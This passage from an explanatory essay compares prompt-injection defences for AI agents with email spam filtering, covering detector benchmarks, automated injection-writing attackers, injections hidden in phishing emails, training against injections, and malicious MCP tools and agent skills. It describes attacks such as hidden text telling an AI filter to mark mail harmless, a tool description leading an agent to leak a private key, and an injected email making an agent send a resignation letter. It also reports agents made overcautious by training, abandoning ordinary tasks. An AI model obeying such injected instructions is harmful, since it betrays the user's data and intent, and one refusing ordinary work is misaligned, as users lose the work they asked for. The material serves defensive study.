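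Wang and colleagues then wrote attacks aimed at DataFilter itself, for instance by telling the filter that the injected instruction was the clean data. These succeeded in at most 1 per cent of cases. Against the automated search from *The Attacker Moves Second*, however, DataFilter failed in 83 per cent of scenarios, so the developers' handwritten attacks had hardly tested it. It was still the best defence in the comparison, and the next best failed in 93 per cent. Some of the successful injections were presented as a necessary step in the user's task, and DataFilter has to keep text that is relevant to that task.

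A search has to start over for each scenario. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small language model to write injections, using only the defended system's replies. The model proposes 15 injections for each training example and gets a reward for each one that works. At first almost none do, and ordinary training then tends to fix on the few phrases that happened to succeed. PISmith counters this by rewarding variety while successes are rare and by giving each rare success up to five times its usual weight. After a training run of 100 examples and 15,000 queries, the model could write injections for new documents without further training.

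Yin and colleagues tested it on 13 sets of questions and documents, with a small open model answering the questions. They compared it with other defences, including PromptArmor and DataSentinel. PromptArmor asks another language model to find and remove injections. DataSentinel gives the text to a deliberately vulnerable model along with a code to repeat, and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the code.

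| Defence | Task score with no attack | Success of a single attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 92% | 100% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 92% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 82% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 89% | 96% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 49% | 71% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 52% | 63% |

The two defences that resisted attacks best also did the most damage to ordinary work. The damage a defence does depends heavily on the material. PIGuard had halved the agent's output in AgentDojo but did almost no damage here. DataFilter lowered the score by eleven points, compared with two in its developers' own tests, and much of the loss came from long documents. On a task that requires finding the right passage in a long text, the score fell from 100 to 34 per cent. A developer can't assume that a detector's published false-positive rate will hold for a different kind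 of text.

These experiments give the attacker the advantage of knowing the user's request. The search worked on one request at a time, and PISmith's model received the request as part of its input. Someone who emails a stranger's agent usually has to guess what the user will ask, though the guess is easy for common requests such as summarising new mail.

### Detecting a lie without context

Many of the injections that succeeded in these tests read like ordinary office messages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real attacks, where the most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the methods that con artists use on people. Filters placed between the agent and the outside world usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind. OpenAI argues that these filters face "the same very difficult problem as detecting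 a lie", often without the necessary context.

The restructuring email described earlier worked in half of the tests in which the user asked the agent to research the day's emails about a process for new employees. To recognise it as an attack, a filter would have to check whether the company really uses the compliance system the email mentions and whether the meeting it refers to took place. The email doesn't contain that context, so no amount of training on the wording of emails can supply it.

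The argument is strongest against classifiers that receive only the text. Defences with more context did better: the judge that had a description of the email assistant, and DataFilter, which had the user's request. A filter with access to the company's calendar and staff directory could check some of the claims in the restructuring email. It would still have to choose which claims to check, and an attacker could use only claims that aren't recorded anywhere. OpenAI concludes that designers should also limit what a deceived agent can do.

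Defenders of detectors can reply that spam filters have never caught the best phishing emails either, but are still worth having because they remove the low-effort attacks that make up most of the total. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this argument, calling detectors "useful—but limited" because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attempts. PIGuard's record against the fixed attack supports this.

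Other results from the same tests weaken it. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack. GPT-5 Mini resisted that attack every time without any detector, presumably because OpenAI had trained it to resist injections, but the search still succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75 per cent of scenarios. As models get better at resisting crude attacks, a detector that stops only those attacks adds less protection, though it remains useful for agents that run on older or cheaper models.

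Well-made attacks are also becoming easier to produce. The search needed a median of 46 attempts to beat the most resistant of the four detectors. The resulting attack works for only one kind of request, but an attacker can send it to everyone likely to make that request, whereas a con artist has to spend time on each victim.

### Injections in real phishing emails

Firms that sell email security have published most of the evidence about injections in real email. They have a commercial interest in making such attacks look common and in choosing examples their own products caught, so their reports are better evidence of what attackers try than of how often the attacks succeed.

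Much of the prompt injection found in email targets AI-based spam filters, not agents. Bertiger and Wescott, of Sublime Security, wrote in 2026 that the most frequent kind hides harmless text in a phishing email. One fake warning about cloud storage contained a copied Adidas newsletter in a font of size zero. Another email hid a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The senders apparently hoped that the extra text would make the message look like a newsletter or a story subscription. Bertiger and Wescott call this prompt injection, but the hidden text gives no instructions. It is the good-word attack, aimed at a newer kind of spam filter. Text that openly tells the AI to ignore its instructions, the form best known from news stories, made up less than 1 per cent of what they saw. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans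 but AI*, Wescott said that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases of the hidden-text trick that week and had not seen it work.

Some phishing emails contain instructions for the filter. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 that the firm StrongestLayer found. Its hidden text told any language model reading it to classify the email as harmless. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a more elaborate case from Sublime. Below a fake request to review a document, the sender had hidden text that imitated data from a web browser and then continued in the voice of an AI assistant, as if the filter had written it. Sublime's system flagged the hidden text, but a filter that combines many signals can still catch a malicious email when an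 attack defeats one of them. In this case, the sender had never written to the company before, the link led through a Google address to a malicious site, and the email included an unrelated conversation.

Tricks also pass from one field to the other. Researchers had shown that attackers can write instructions in invisible Unicode characters that a model can still read. Microsoft (2026) searched real mail for this and found a large phishing campaign that used the characters to evade ordinary filters instead. The sender had put them inside words such as "funding" so that the filters would no longer recognise the words, much as spammers once did with HTML comments. According to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026), the number of messages that matched Microsoft's search rose from about 21,000 on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next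 day. Counting those matches as prompt injections would have greatly overstated the number of attacks on AI.

By October 2026, firms were also reporting emails aimed at agents. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a case that Sublime observed on 22 October. Financial controllers received emails with fake invoices for about $88,000 and a discount about to expire. The emails also contained invisible instructions for any agent that might summarise or act on them.

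Hiding the text makes these attacks easier to catch, just as misspelling words makes spam easier to catch. Ordinary software can find invisible characters and zero-size fonts without interpreting the words, and can remove them before a model reads the message. These checks don't catch an injection written in visible text and worded as a polite request from a colleague.

### What spam filters had that detectors lack

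Users of agents have no equivalent of the "report spam" button, and they often have nothing to report because they may see only a finished summary, not the text behind it. Developers therefore have to make their own examples of attacks. DataFilter's training attacks were artificial, and the LLMail-Inject emails came from contestants who all had nearly the same goal. Abdelnabi and colleagues advise against training directly on the LLMail-Inject emails for that reason. Automated attackers such as PISmith can produce any number of new examples, but these are limited to what a particular model can generate, which may differ from what criminals send.

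Attackers can download PromptGuard or DataFilter and practise against it in private as often as they like. A spammer could test a large provider's filter only by sending it messages, which gave the provider a chance to notice. Keeping a detector secret helps only partly, because attackers can still query it through the product that uses it, as Nasr and colleagues did with Model Armor. Teams in LLMail-Inject also noticed that emails that beat the strongest defence tended to work against the others, so practising on one system can help against another.

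The deepest difference from spam is that injected instructions may use exactly the same words as legitimate ones. An advertisement for fake watches is spam in almost anyone's inbox, and its wording usually identifies it. But one successful email in LLMail-Inject was the contest website's own description of the task, which stated facts about the situation and ended with the attacker's goal. Another was a casual note from a supposed friend, asking the reader to send a confirmation that the boss was waiting for. If a real colleague had sent that note, the assistant might have been right to help. A detector that judges only the wording has to give the real note and the fake one the same score, so any threshold will be wrong for one of them.

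## Training the one who reads the message

Email providers could retrain their filters every day, but not the people who read whatever got through. With an agent, a model reads the message, and its developer can train it to resist injected instructions. This is probably the biggest advantage defenders of agents have over defenders of email. Between 2025 and 2026 the best models became much harder to fool, although attackers who keep trying still succeed in some situations.

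### Phishing training for people

Employers try to train the human readers of email. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested the usual method on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. They randomly assigned the employees to different kinds of training or to none, then sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails over eight months. Employees in the training groups got a short lesson whenever they clicked on a phishing link.

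Trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but about 31 per cent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. By the end of the study, more than half of the employees had clicked on at least one link.

The effect was small partly because most people spent a minute or less on the lesson. Employees who completed an interactive lesson did better later, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

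A developer can train a model on thousands of attacks, and every copy of the model then has all of that training. The copies also share any remaining weakness, so an email that fools one is likely to fool many others, whereas hospital employees differ in what they fall for.

### Teaching a model whose instructions count

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. The operator's system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, and then text from tools, such as web pages and search results. They made training examples in which a lower-ranked text conflicts with a higher-ranked one. In these examples, the correct answer is the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. In other examples the two agree, so the model doesn't learn to ignore users altogether.

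StruQ, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a simpler distinction between one trusted request and the data that comes with it. Special markers separate the two, and ordinary software deletes any copies of the markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. The developer then trains the model on examples that have instructions planted in the data and a correct answer that responds only to the trusted request. SecAlign, a later method, gives the model two answers for each example, one that serves the user and one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

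Both methods depend on the attacks used in training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that these attacks come from a handful of handwritten templates, so the model learns to resist a style of writing. An injection without any commands can then get through. One of their examples reads like a report of work in progress. The writer has found that Alice is the most active member of a channel, and presents sending her a link as a way to celebrate her contributions.

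He and colleagues tested seven defences, including a successor to SecAlign, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaged across the defences, the most successful fixed attack on each worked 21.7 per cent of the time, and the most successful attack that adapted to the defence worked 41.8 per cent of the time. The difference probably overstates the effect of adapting, because the fixed attacks were run on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases selected as vulnerable. Still, the successor to SecAlign was among the defences that looked strong against fixed attacks and did much worse against adaptive ones.

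### OpenAI's retraining loop

A developer can replace the handwritten templates with an automated attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one for Atlas, a browser whose agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. The model tries many attacks, and training reinforces whatever led to a success.

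This model can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model then revises the draft, and may repeat this several times before producing a final version. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against these attacks, giving priority to those that the current version fails to resist. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context.

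In one of these attacks, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send the chief executive a letter resigning on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on it and sent the resignation instead. By December 2025, OpenAI had given all Atlas users a model trained on attacks that the loop had found.

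The loop provides fresh examples of what currently gets past agents, as the "report spam" button did for filters. It can even find an attack before any criminal has used it. OpenAI's attacker also has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning. But OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the retraining, and it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

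### When a larger collection of attacks trains a weaker agent

An automated attacker that finds one good trick can repeat it thousands of times. In November 2026, the team that had tested the seven defences published evidence in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that this repetition can spoil the training. The team ran two attack tools, PISmith (the injection-writing model described earlier) and the similar RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282.

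The team then retrained Qwen3-4B and another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on each collection. They used two methods, reinforcement learning and imitation of the actions the model had taken when no attack was present. They then attacked the retrained models in 40 AgentDojo scenarios, using three kinds of attack that were absent from the training. The table gives the success rate of the most successful of the three.

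| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported this as agents becoming easier to hijack after training on more attacks. They were easier to hijack than agents trained on the smaller collection, but not necessarily easier than untrained ones. Zorz notes that the team chose the 40 scenarios because simple attacks had already worked in them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

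The first row shows a large difference, 19 hijacked scenarios against 11, but the other rows differ by only one or two. The collections also came from different tools, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. It does show that a developer can't judge a training set by the number of successful attacks in it.

He and colleagues think the problem is a lack of variety. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could score well by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To compare attacks by technique instead, the team had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent. They sorted the descriptions into recurring techniques and scored, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained a separate set of attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's also stopped improving early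 in the run.

PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward if an injection works and uses a technique not already covered by earlier ones. Its collection of injections reached a score of about 0.60. PIPETTE also trains the agent to reason about whether an action serves the user's request. Against adaptive attacks, the resulting agents failed in 0 to 10 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and how the agent trains on them, this result alone doesn't show how much the variety of attacks contributed.

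Training can also make an agent too cautious. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40 per cent of ordinary tasks before it was trained by imitation and about 16 per cent afterwards. He and colleagues suggest that such agents may learn to give up when harmless text contains something that looks like a command. PIPETTE avoided this with Qwen3-4B, which completed 62 per cent of ordinary tasks before training and 65 per cent after.

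### How often commercial models obey an injection

The large commercial models resist injections much better than these small ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, contains unusually detailed results. One test uses a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. People competed to write injections for 28 scenarios in which an agent could do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or deleting files. The organisers selected 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models.

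Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with a single attempt and 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. The most resistant model from another company was Muse Spark, at 16.5 per cent within 15 attempts. The three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ranged from 20.0 per cent for Sol, the most capable, to 43.9 per cent for Luna. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some. It warned against comparing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest, because that model had been a target in the competition that produced the attacks.

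Three other tests used attackers who had refined their injections through repeated trials. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. In all cases the model could reason before acting.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
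| Using a computer's graphical interface | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Web browsing | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The last column reflects added safeguards as well as the model's training. In coding and computer use, these safeguards are injection detectors. In browsing, a second classifier also blocks dangerous tool calls. The zero result doesn't rule out successful attacks. If attacks could succeed in 2 per cent of similar scenarios, a test of 129 scenarios would still produce no successes about 7 per cent of the time.

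A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool. Without safeguards, browsing attacks succeeded in 29.7 per cent of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 but in 0.93 per cent against Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, which is open to all users and has stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Sonnet 5 also resisted attacks better than Opus 5 in browsing and coding, but less well in computer use. A company that switches to a newer or stronger model therefore needs to test how well that model resists attacks in the setting where its agents work.

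Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant overall. But the card also reports that in some cases Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions, and that it refused harmful requests from users at the lowest rate of the models tested. Refusing a harmful user and ignoring an injection are different skills, so a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

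### Why repeated attempts help less than expected

If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

For Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, this gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0 per cent, but the measured figure was 2.0 per cent. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even a rate of 0.15 per cent for one attempt would give 2.2 per cent. The measured figure is also lower than the calculated one for other models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and an older Gray Swan benchmark.

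| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula gives too high a figure because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. When an attempt fails, the scenario is more likely to be one of the hard ones, so the next attempt there is less likely than average to succeed.

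The computer-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All the successes were in one scenario, where about 7.5 per cent of attempts worked. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, we would expect at least one success in about two thirds of the scenarios.

This is good for most users but bad for anyone whose agent works in the weak scenario. In the browsing test, 11 scenarios had at least one successful attempt, and about four in ten attempts in those scenarios succeeded.

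The formula can also give too low a figure because it assumes the attacker learns nothing from failure. That is roughly true of someone working through a fixed list, but an attacker who revises the text after each failure can have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

### What a fixed benchmark can show

In late 2025, Opus 4.5 was the most resistant of the leading models, but an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time. That figure can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0 per cent, because it comes from Anthropic's report on an older Gray Swan test, Agent Red Teaming, which used different attacks and scenarios. Anthropic has since retired that test because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so it no longer distinguished one model from the next. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be compared more safely because both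 were tested on the same benchmark, where success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 to 2.0 per cent.

Results from different tests can even make a model seem to be getting worse. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026. The later Opus 4.8 failed to resist 7.03 per cent of attempts in coding. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the model had become weaker or the test harder. In the same report, attacks on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th, so a buyer who looked only at the coding score would have badly misjudged the model. VentureBeat later noted that other developers didn't break down their results by setting as Anthropic did.

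A fixed benchmark is useful for comparing models and for noticing when a new version has lost some of its resistance. Any successful attack also proves that a weakness exists. A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a model has no weaknesses, because the attacks on the list were written for older models, and a developer may have trained the new one on similar text. Lowd and Meek's test of retrained spam filters had the same limitation. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

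Tests with adaptive attackers reduce this problem but don't remove it. The coding test tried attacks on Opus 5 from an attacker that had practised on earlier models. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life because real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and because repeated attempts make them easier to detect. The first reason is weaker for widely used products, which an attacker can buy and practise on, and the second holds only if someone tracks where the failed attempts came from.

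## Judging senders and tools by reputation

Mail operators also judge a message by its sender's reputation, which is a score or a place on a list based on the sender's past behavior. A server can use it to reject a known spammer's message before receiving any of the text, so it helps even when the wording isn't suspicious. People who use agents also rely on reputation when they install the tool with the most downloads, and in 2025 and 2026 attackers repeatedly faked or borrowed the track records those people relied on.

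### The first blocklist

In 1997 the engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began listing IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) that had sent them spam or otherwise misbehaved. They first sent the list to network operators who wanted to block all traffic from those addresses, according to *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010). The list became known as the Real-time Blackhole List (RBL), and its descendant belonged to the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS).

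Many operators wanted to refuse only the mail. In October 1997 Eric Ziegast, who worked for Vixie, put the list into the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to look up internet names. Vixie (2008) recalled in *History Question* that Ziegast needed only four lines of mail-server rules to consult the list.

Suppose a machine at 192.0.2.99 connects to deliver mail, and the receiving server uses a list called bad.example.com. The server reverses the four parts of the address, adds the name of the list, and looks up 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. If the address is on the list, DNS returns a conventional value such as 127.0.0.2, and a second record can give the reason. If not, DNS replies that the name doesn't exist. The reversal puts the most general part of the address last, as in a domain name, so one wildcard entry can cover a block of neighbouring addresses.

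A server can check several lists this way on every connection and either disconnect at the first match or count each match towards a spam score. Levine notes that legitimate mail usually comes from an address on no list, and servers accept it. Blocklists therefore don't stop a new spammer until someone lists the spammer's address.

### Who decides what goes on the list

The operator of each list decides whom to add and remove. Levine's document standardises the lookup but not those policies, so a mail administrator who uses a list lets its operator make part of the decision about which mail to accept.

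That gave a few volunteers a lot of power. *RBL Update* (Vixie, 1998) reported in June that the RBL had just blocked Microsoft for the second time, for three and a half days, because spammers were relaying mail through its servers. Even Microsoft customers who had never sent spam could not reach networks that used the list. Microsoft moved its relays to different addresses during the block, and Vixie supposed it hoped nobody would notice.

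Lists also caused trouble when they closed. Some operators shut theirs down by listing every address on the internet, so any server still consulting those lists rejected all its incoming mail. In another case, someone registered the lapsed domain of an abandoned list and pointed every name under it at a web server, so every lookup seemed to find a match. As a safeguard, Levine says every list of IPv4 addresses must include 127.0.0.2 and must never include 127.0.0.1, so a server can check both to tell whether the list still works. Vixie was still getting queries for a retired list in 2008, and he kept answering that no address was on it because he did not want to bounce anybody's mail to make a point.

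### Scoring domains

An IP address is a poor basis for a sender's reputation. The sender can move to a new address, the provider can then reassign the old one, and a single server can carry mail for hundreds of businesses. A domain name stays with its owner even when the IP address changes or is shared.

Levine describes lists of domains that work like the address lists, and allowlists that return a reputation score, typically from 0 to 100. In 2010, domain blocklists were still far less common than address blocklists. One difficulty was that From lines are easy to forge. If a receiver scored domains without checking them, a spammer could send mail under a bank's domain, benefit from its good reputation, and leave the bank to receive the complaints. An IP address is harder to fake because the receiving server has to send its replies there. Domain reputation for senders became dependable only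 with a check such as DKIM, in which a domain signs its mail. Filters could score the domains in links without such a check, because spammers who want customers have to link to their own sites.

### How spammers kept their records clean

One way spammers got around blocklists was to use botnets, networks of home computers running hidden software that lets somebody else control them. Each computer has its own address, usually with no record of sending mail, and a spammer who loses one to a blocklist still has thousands more. List operators responded by listing the address ranges that internet providers assign to home customers, who normally send mail through the provider's server. One of Levine's sample entries gives "Dynamic address" as its reason. Such an address is suspicious if it delivers mail directly, but normal if it appears earlier in the route of a message that the provider relayed.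 Blocking direct mail from these addresses also blocks the occasional hobbyist who runs a legitimate mail server at home.

Other spammers rent many addresses and send very little from each, which operators call snowshoe spam because a snowshoe spreads a person's weight. A million messages spread evenly over 10,000 addresses is only 100 per address, so a blocklist that adds an address only after 500 bad messages would add none of them. Operators can list whole ranges of addresses instead, but then they also block honest customers of the same hosting company.

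A patient spammer builds a good reputation by sending small amounts of harmless mail for weeks before the real campaign. Honest businesses also start slowly on a new server, because receivers distrust sudden surges of mail, so the two look alike until the spam begins.

With the last method, the spammer doesn't need a sending record of their own. They open or steal an account at a large webmail or newsletter service, whose servers also send millions of legitimate messages. A receiver can't block those servers without losing the legitimate mail, so it depends on the service to close the account. In a variant called replay, the spammer gets the service to sign one message and then resends it in bulk from other servers.

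### The price of free names

All of these methods exploit how easy it is to get a new identity. *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies how this affects communities that rely on reputation. People can still cooperate if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members until they have built a record.

A simplified version of the reasoning fits in one line. Suppose cheating once is worth g, a new name costs c, and the poor treatment a newcomer has to sit through costs d. Cheating and starting again under a new name pays whenever

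g > c + d

If names are free, c is zero, and removing the temptation takes dues at least as large as the gain from cheating. Honest newcomers pay them too, since nobody can tell them apart from cheats returning under new names.

Friedman and Resnick modeled many players who meet at random, can change their names, and occasionally make mistakes. They proved that no equilibrium in this model sustains significantly more cooperation than dues-paying does, so the nicer policy of welcoming newcomers and punishing only those who misbehave can't work much better. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on the paper, covers two remedies: payments for identifiers, which raise c, and identifier commitments, which stop people from swapping one name for another. A fee also keeps out honest people who can't afford it.

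In email, a domain costs a few dollars a year, and large providers treat mail from new senders with suspicion. These modest barriers deter many spammers because a new name earns only what a batch of advertisements brings in before filters block the sender. Someone who publishes a malicious tool for agents under a new name can gain much more, sometimes everything in the user's cryptocurrency wallet.

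### Tools that change after approval

Many agents connect to tools and data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program called an MCP server provides the tools and a written description of each one, which goes into the model's context. The user usually sees only a short version of the description.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) showed what a hostile tool description can do. Its researchers built a tool that adds two numbers, and in its description they instructed the model to first read the user's private login key and pass it to the tool as a "sidenote". Cursor, a coding agent, did so. The user had to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the key. In a second experiment, the adding tool's description included a false claim that all email had to go to a particular address to avoid a technical fault. The agent then used a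 separate, trustworthy email tool to send the user's mail to the attacker. The email tool's good record gave no protection, because the model had also read the adding tool's description.

Invariant Labs also pointed out that a server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which the firm called a "rug pull". The approval is tied to the tool's name, so it still applies after the description changes. The suggested fix is pinning, in which the agent's software stores a fingerprint computed from the exact text of the approved version and refuses any version that doesn't match.

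Pinning works only if the software checks that the code it receives is the pinned version. According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), the security firm AIR disclosed in September 2026 that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that they had received it.

A tool can also stay the same while the instructions it fetches from elsewhere change. AIR had tried this in June with a skill, a package of written instructions that teaches an agent a task. The skill was harmless but contained a link. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that it passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and reached 26,000 agents, though that count comes from AIR, which sells security products. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*,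 reports that AIR then swapped the content behind the link. The method doesn't depend on how many agents the skill reached, because a reviewer can approve only what is behind a link on the day of the review.

### Two days of good behaviour

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in actual use was postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the delivery company Postmark. Someone unconnected to Postmark had copied the company's real tool and published fifteen clean versions under the same name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. They then added one line in version 1.0.16 that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an outside address.

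Koi, the security firm that discovered the line, described it as a betrayal of trust, because developers had come to rely on the tool and its publisher was a real engineer in Paris with legitimate projects. Koi warned that a tool can behave well "for months" before it turns malicious. That may be true in general, but this one turned after about two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious one to 17 September. Counting the tool's fifteen versions without checking their dates would therefore suggest a longer history than it had.

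The damage is also uncertain. Koi assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and guessed from this that 300 organisations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. But The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total.

The agent called an email tool to send an email, and the tool's ordinary code added the extra recipient. This was not prompt injection, so training the model to resist injections would not have helped. The same is true of the fake cryptocurrency tools in The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), which launched their malware before the agent made any calls.

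### Marketplaces full of new names

OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, became popular in early 2026, along with ClawHub, the marketplace where its users share skills. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, about 12 per cent. Of these, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. A typical one claimed to track a wallet or summarise videos, but told the user to first install a "prerequisite", which was a program that stole passwords. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones.

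New names are easy to get. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a publisher needed only one file of instructions and an account more than a week old, and investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. In the inequality, c was zero and d was a week's wait. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that attackers republished the same skill under new names and authors.

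Koi's 12 per cent comes from one young marketplace during an attack campaign. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or 0.16 per cent. The true share was probably higher, since this counts only confirmed cases, but a user's risk clearly depends a lot on where and when they install skills.

Users who wanted some sign of quality looked at download counts, which could be faked. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that in January 2026 the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless test skill and used a script to add 4,000 downloads to it. Two months later, the security firm Silverfort found that although ClawHub limited how often one person's downloads counted, anyone could call the function that raised the counter. *Hijacking trust* describes how Silverfort's researchers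 requested more than 20,000 downloads of their own test skill, which rose to first place in its category. It ran about 3,900 times in the next six days. Without a comparison skill, we can't tell how many of those runs were due to the fake count. But when the researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to pick a skill for managing email, it chose theirs, citing its high score. ClawHub fixed the fault within a day of Silverfort's report.

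Attackers can also wait for real downloads before making a tool malicious, which is almost the same method patient spammers use. On skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, they copied existing skills under similar names, left the copies harmless until people had installed them, and then added instructions to steal credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of such skills reached 1.7 million installs, counting repeat installs by the same user. Zenity, the firm that found them, also saw hundreds of empty packages with names reserved for later.

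### Where reputation helps an agent

Reputation still helps against mass campaigns, for agents as for email. One actor accounted for 54.1 per cent of the malicious activity reported in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, so removing a single publisher can eliminate much of the threat. Old address blocklists also help. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the server behind the early ClawHub malware still active more than three months after researchers had published its address. A computer that checked a blocklist before connecting would have avoided that server. But two skills that appeared on 17 May used the familiar fake prerequisite with a new server, and an old list would have missed it, just as the RBL at first missed Microsoft's relocated relays.

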